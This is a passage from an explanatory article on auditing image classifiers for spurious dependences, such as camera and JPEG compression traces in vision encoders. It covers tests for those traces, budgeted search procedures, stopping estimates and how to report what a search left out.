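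In another test, a classifier identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the largest share of the variance in the classifier's final score to sex. When the researchers retrained the classifier on data in which sex no longer correlated with binge drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result.

The rule for shared variance can make a concept seem irrelevant even when the model uses it. If flowers and bright light nearly always occur together and a vase classifier uses both, the rule could assign most of the credit to light and little to flowers. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a convention for screening and recommend follow-up tests.

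### Camera and processing traces

The last row of the table is the hardest case. A camera's lens, sensor and software leave faint, often invisible patterns in a photograph's pixels, and so do resizing, sharpening and compression.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of image processing in the embeddings of 47 vision encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings. They processed photographs in different ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the embeddings. On ImageNet, with encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, the classifier was over 80% accurate at distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression, three levels of sharpening and three amounts of resizing. Guessing would be 17%, 33% and 33% accurate, respectively.

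The camera test used 356,459 Flickr photographs with information about the camera. The central 95% of each photograph was covered so that its subject would reveal little. The classifier had to choose between nine manufacturers, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. It was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% with some.

This shows that the traces are present in the embeddings, but not that they affect an answer. To test whether they do, Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by the labels of the training photographs with the most similar embeddings. If the test photograph was a heavily compressed picture of a cup, for example, one version of the experiment used training photographs in which the cups had the same compression and everything else had a different one. The second version reversed this. Accuracy differed markedly between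 the two versions for some encoders, and JPEG compression had the largest effect.

An ordinary robustness test could easily have missed this. When all the training photographs had one setting and the test photograph had another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. The trace reduced accuracy most when it made photographs of the wrong class look more similar to the test photograph than photographs of the right class did.

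Real cameras had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether each encoder could match one photograph to another of the same object or scene. An encoder that otherwise almost always succeeded could drop below 85% accuracy when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the photograph it was given.

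In August 2026, Stojnić and colleagues linked this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. They measured the association between class and JPEG setting with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive, although the two versions differ in other ways. Their experiments with recompressed photographs provide stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the correlation. In those experiments, a network trained with a strong link between class and compression also encoded more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture.

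The researchers found links between topic and camera settings in about 40 million captioned web images. For example, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V) was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The traces consistently disturbed answers most in the networks trained on the set with the strongest association.

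The effect can be small in an ordinary network. In one trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the helpful and harmful arrangements of JPEG settings, and by 4.2 points for resizing. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale images during training, and a corrective layer afterwards, reduced these differences to 0.3 and 0.7 points, but overall accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%.

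### Tests that reveal a trace

The most direct test is to save the same photograph in several ways and compare the model's scores. The copies differ only in how they were processed, so any consistent change in score shows that the model depends on the processing. Scores are best compared separately for each class, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

An investigator with access to the embeddings can also train a linear classifier to predict the processing. The classifier is useful for screening, but it cannot show that the network uses the trace. Stojnić and colleagues found that several networks encoded JPEG settings strongly in their early layers. In deeper layers, this encoding weakened in the network trained on ordinary photographs but continued to strengthen in the one trained with a strong link between class and compression. An investigator can test whether the trace affects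 the network's answer by arranging the settings to help or hurt its performance, as Ramos and colleagues did.

Testing whether a model is sensitive to camera differences requires paired photographs of the same scene taken with different cameras, because nobody can change the camera after taking the picture. Testing JPEG compression first may still give a hint, since models sensitive to one kind of trace tended to be sensitive to others.

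Agents face an extra difficulty because the pictures they generate may contain traces too. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality settings. It was about as sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing as a network trained on photographs. They suggest that image generators reproduce traces from their own training data. If so, generated classrooms and parks could differ in their traces as well as their contents, and the traces could cause part of a gap in "teacher" scores between them. Shrinking and compressing both sets heavily in the same way should weaken the differences in traces. If the gap remains, traces are a less likely explanation.

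### Combining the methods

People are still worth including in a combined search. Casper and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with CLIP, which was worse at matching the synthesised pictures to the planted triggers, although a newer model might do better.

The images used to propose attributes should be separate from those used to test them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of language models, is a useful example. A language model proposed concepts from 30 inputs per dataset. The researchers then tested each remaining concept on between 766 and 2,500 inputs, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts tested.

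With a small budget, meaning one target class and a day or two of work, a sensible procedure is:

1. Write down 20 to 30 attributes with someone who knows the subject, before looking at any results. Include lighting, camera angle and the age and gender of any people.

2. Save 100 photographs at different JPEG qualities, sizes, brightnesses and sharpnesses, and compare the scores. A short program can do this in minutes.

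3. Spend an hour looking at exemplars, low-scoring images, errors and random images.

4. Run an agent three times with different instructions. Keep all its hypotheses, including the rejected ones.

5. Choose the five candidates that would matter most if they were real. Test each on 25 edited pairs made from photographs that nobody has used yet, with control edits, and require p < 0.01 (5% divided by five).

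With a large budget, the aim is to make the searches less alike and to measure how well they work:

1. Let two inspectors, an agent and an analysis of captions and features each produce candidates without seeing the others' results.

2. Use captioners and language models from several developers, and give the agent exemplars from the model's own training images.

3. Run the full set of processing tests, and photograph matched scenes if the model will receive pictures from different cameras.

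4. Screen the pooled candidates on half the images. Confirm the survivors on the other half with edits, a second image editor and real photographs.

5. Test all four cases for any two attributes that often occur together.

6. Plant dependences in copies of the model, several for each row of the table, and run the whole procedure on the copies. The people searching should not know what to expect.

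The last step directly estimates P(find) for each kind of dependence, but the estimate is precise only with many planted cases. A method that finds five out of five could still have a true success rate of only 55%.

### When to stop

An investigator can estimate whether another run is likely to add anything. A standard estimate of the chance that the next finding will be new is

(number of attributes found exactly once) / (total number of findings, counting repeats)

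If ten runs produce 40 confirmed findings and four of the attributes appear only once, the chance that the next finding is new is about 4/40, or 10%. When this chance falls below about 5%, switching methods is usually better than repeating the same one. The estimate covers only attributes that the current method can propose, so it could reach zero for an agent that never proposes compression, even if the model depends on it.

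The unexplained share can also be a reason to keep investigating. For a model that estimates age from brain scans, ICON assigned about 77% of the variance in the predictions to actual age and under 1% to a few other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained by age or any of the 30 listed concepts. This figure doesn't show the cause, so the next step would be to try a method that can propose new attributes.

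How thorough the search should be also depends on what the model is for. The small procedure may be enough for a tool that searches holiday photographs. For a pedestrian detector, the search should continue until each kind of attribute in the table has been properly looked for with at least one method that can propose it.

### Reporting what the search left out

A report on the search should separate three groups of attributes:

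- *Tested:* give the result, the number of images and the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect. With 25 pairs, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a threshold of p < 0.01, an effect has to be about 0.06 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A result of "no significant effect" therefore leaves room for a smaller one.

- *Proposed but not tested:* give the reason, such as an image editor that could not turn a biker around without changing the street.

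- *Never proposed:* no one can list these individually, but the report can name the kinds of attribute that its methods were unable to propose.

The report should also name the language models, image tools and photograph collections. It should give the number of runs and any categories or examples in the agent's instructions. For the vase classifier, the coverage statement might read: "We tested objects, room settings, lighting and JPEG quality on 400 indoor photographs. We did not test outdoor scenes, different cameras or combinations of three or more attributes."
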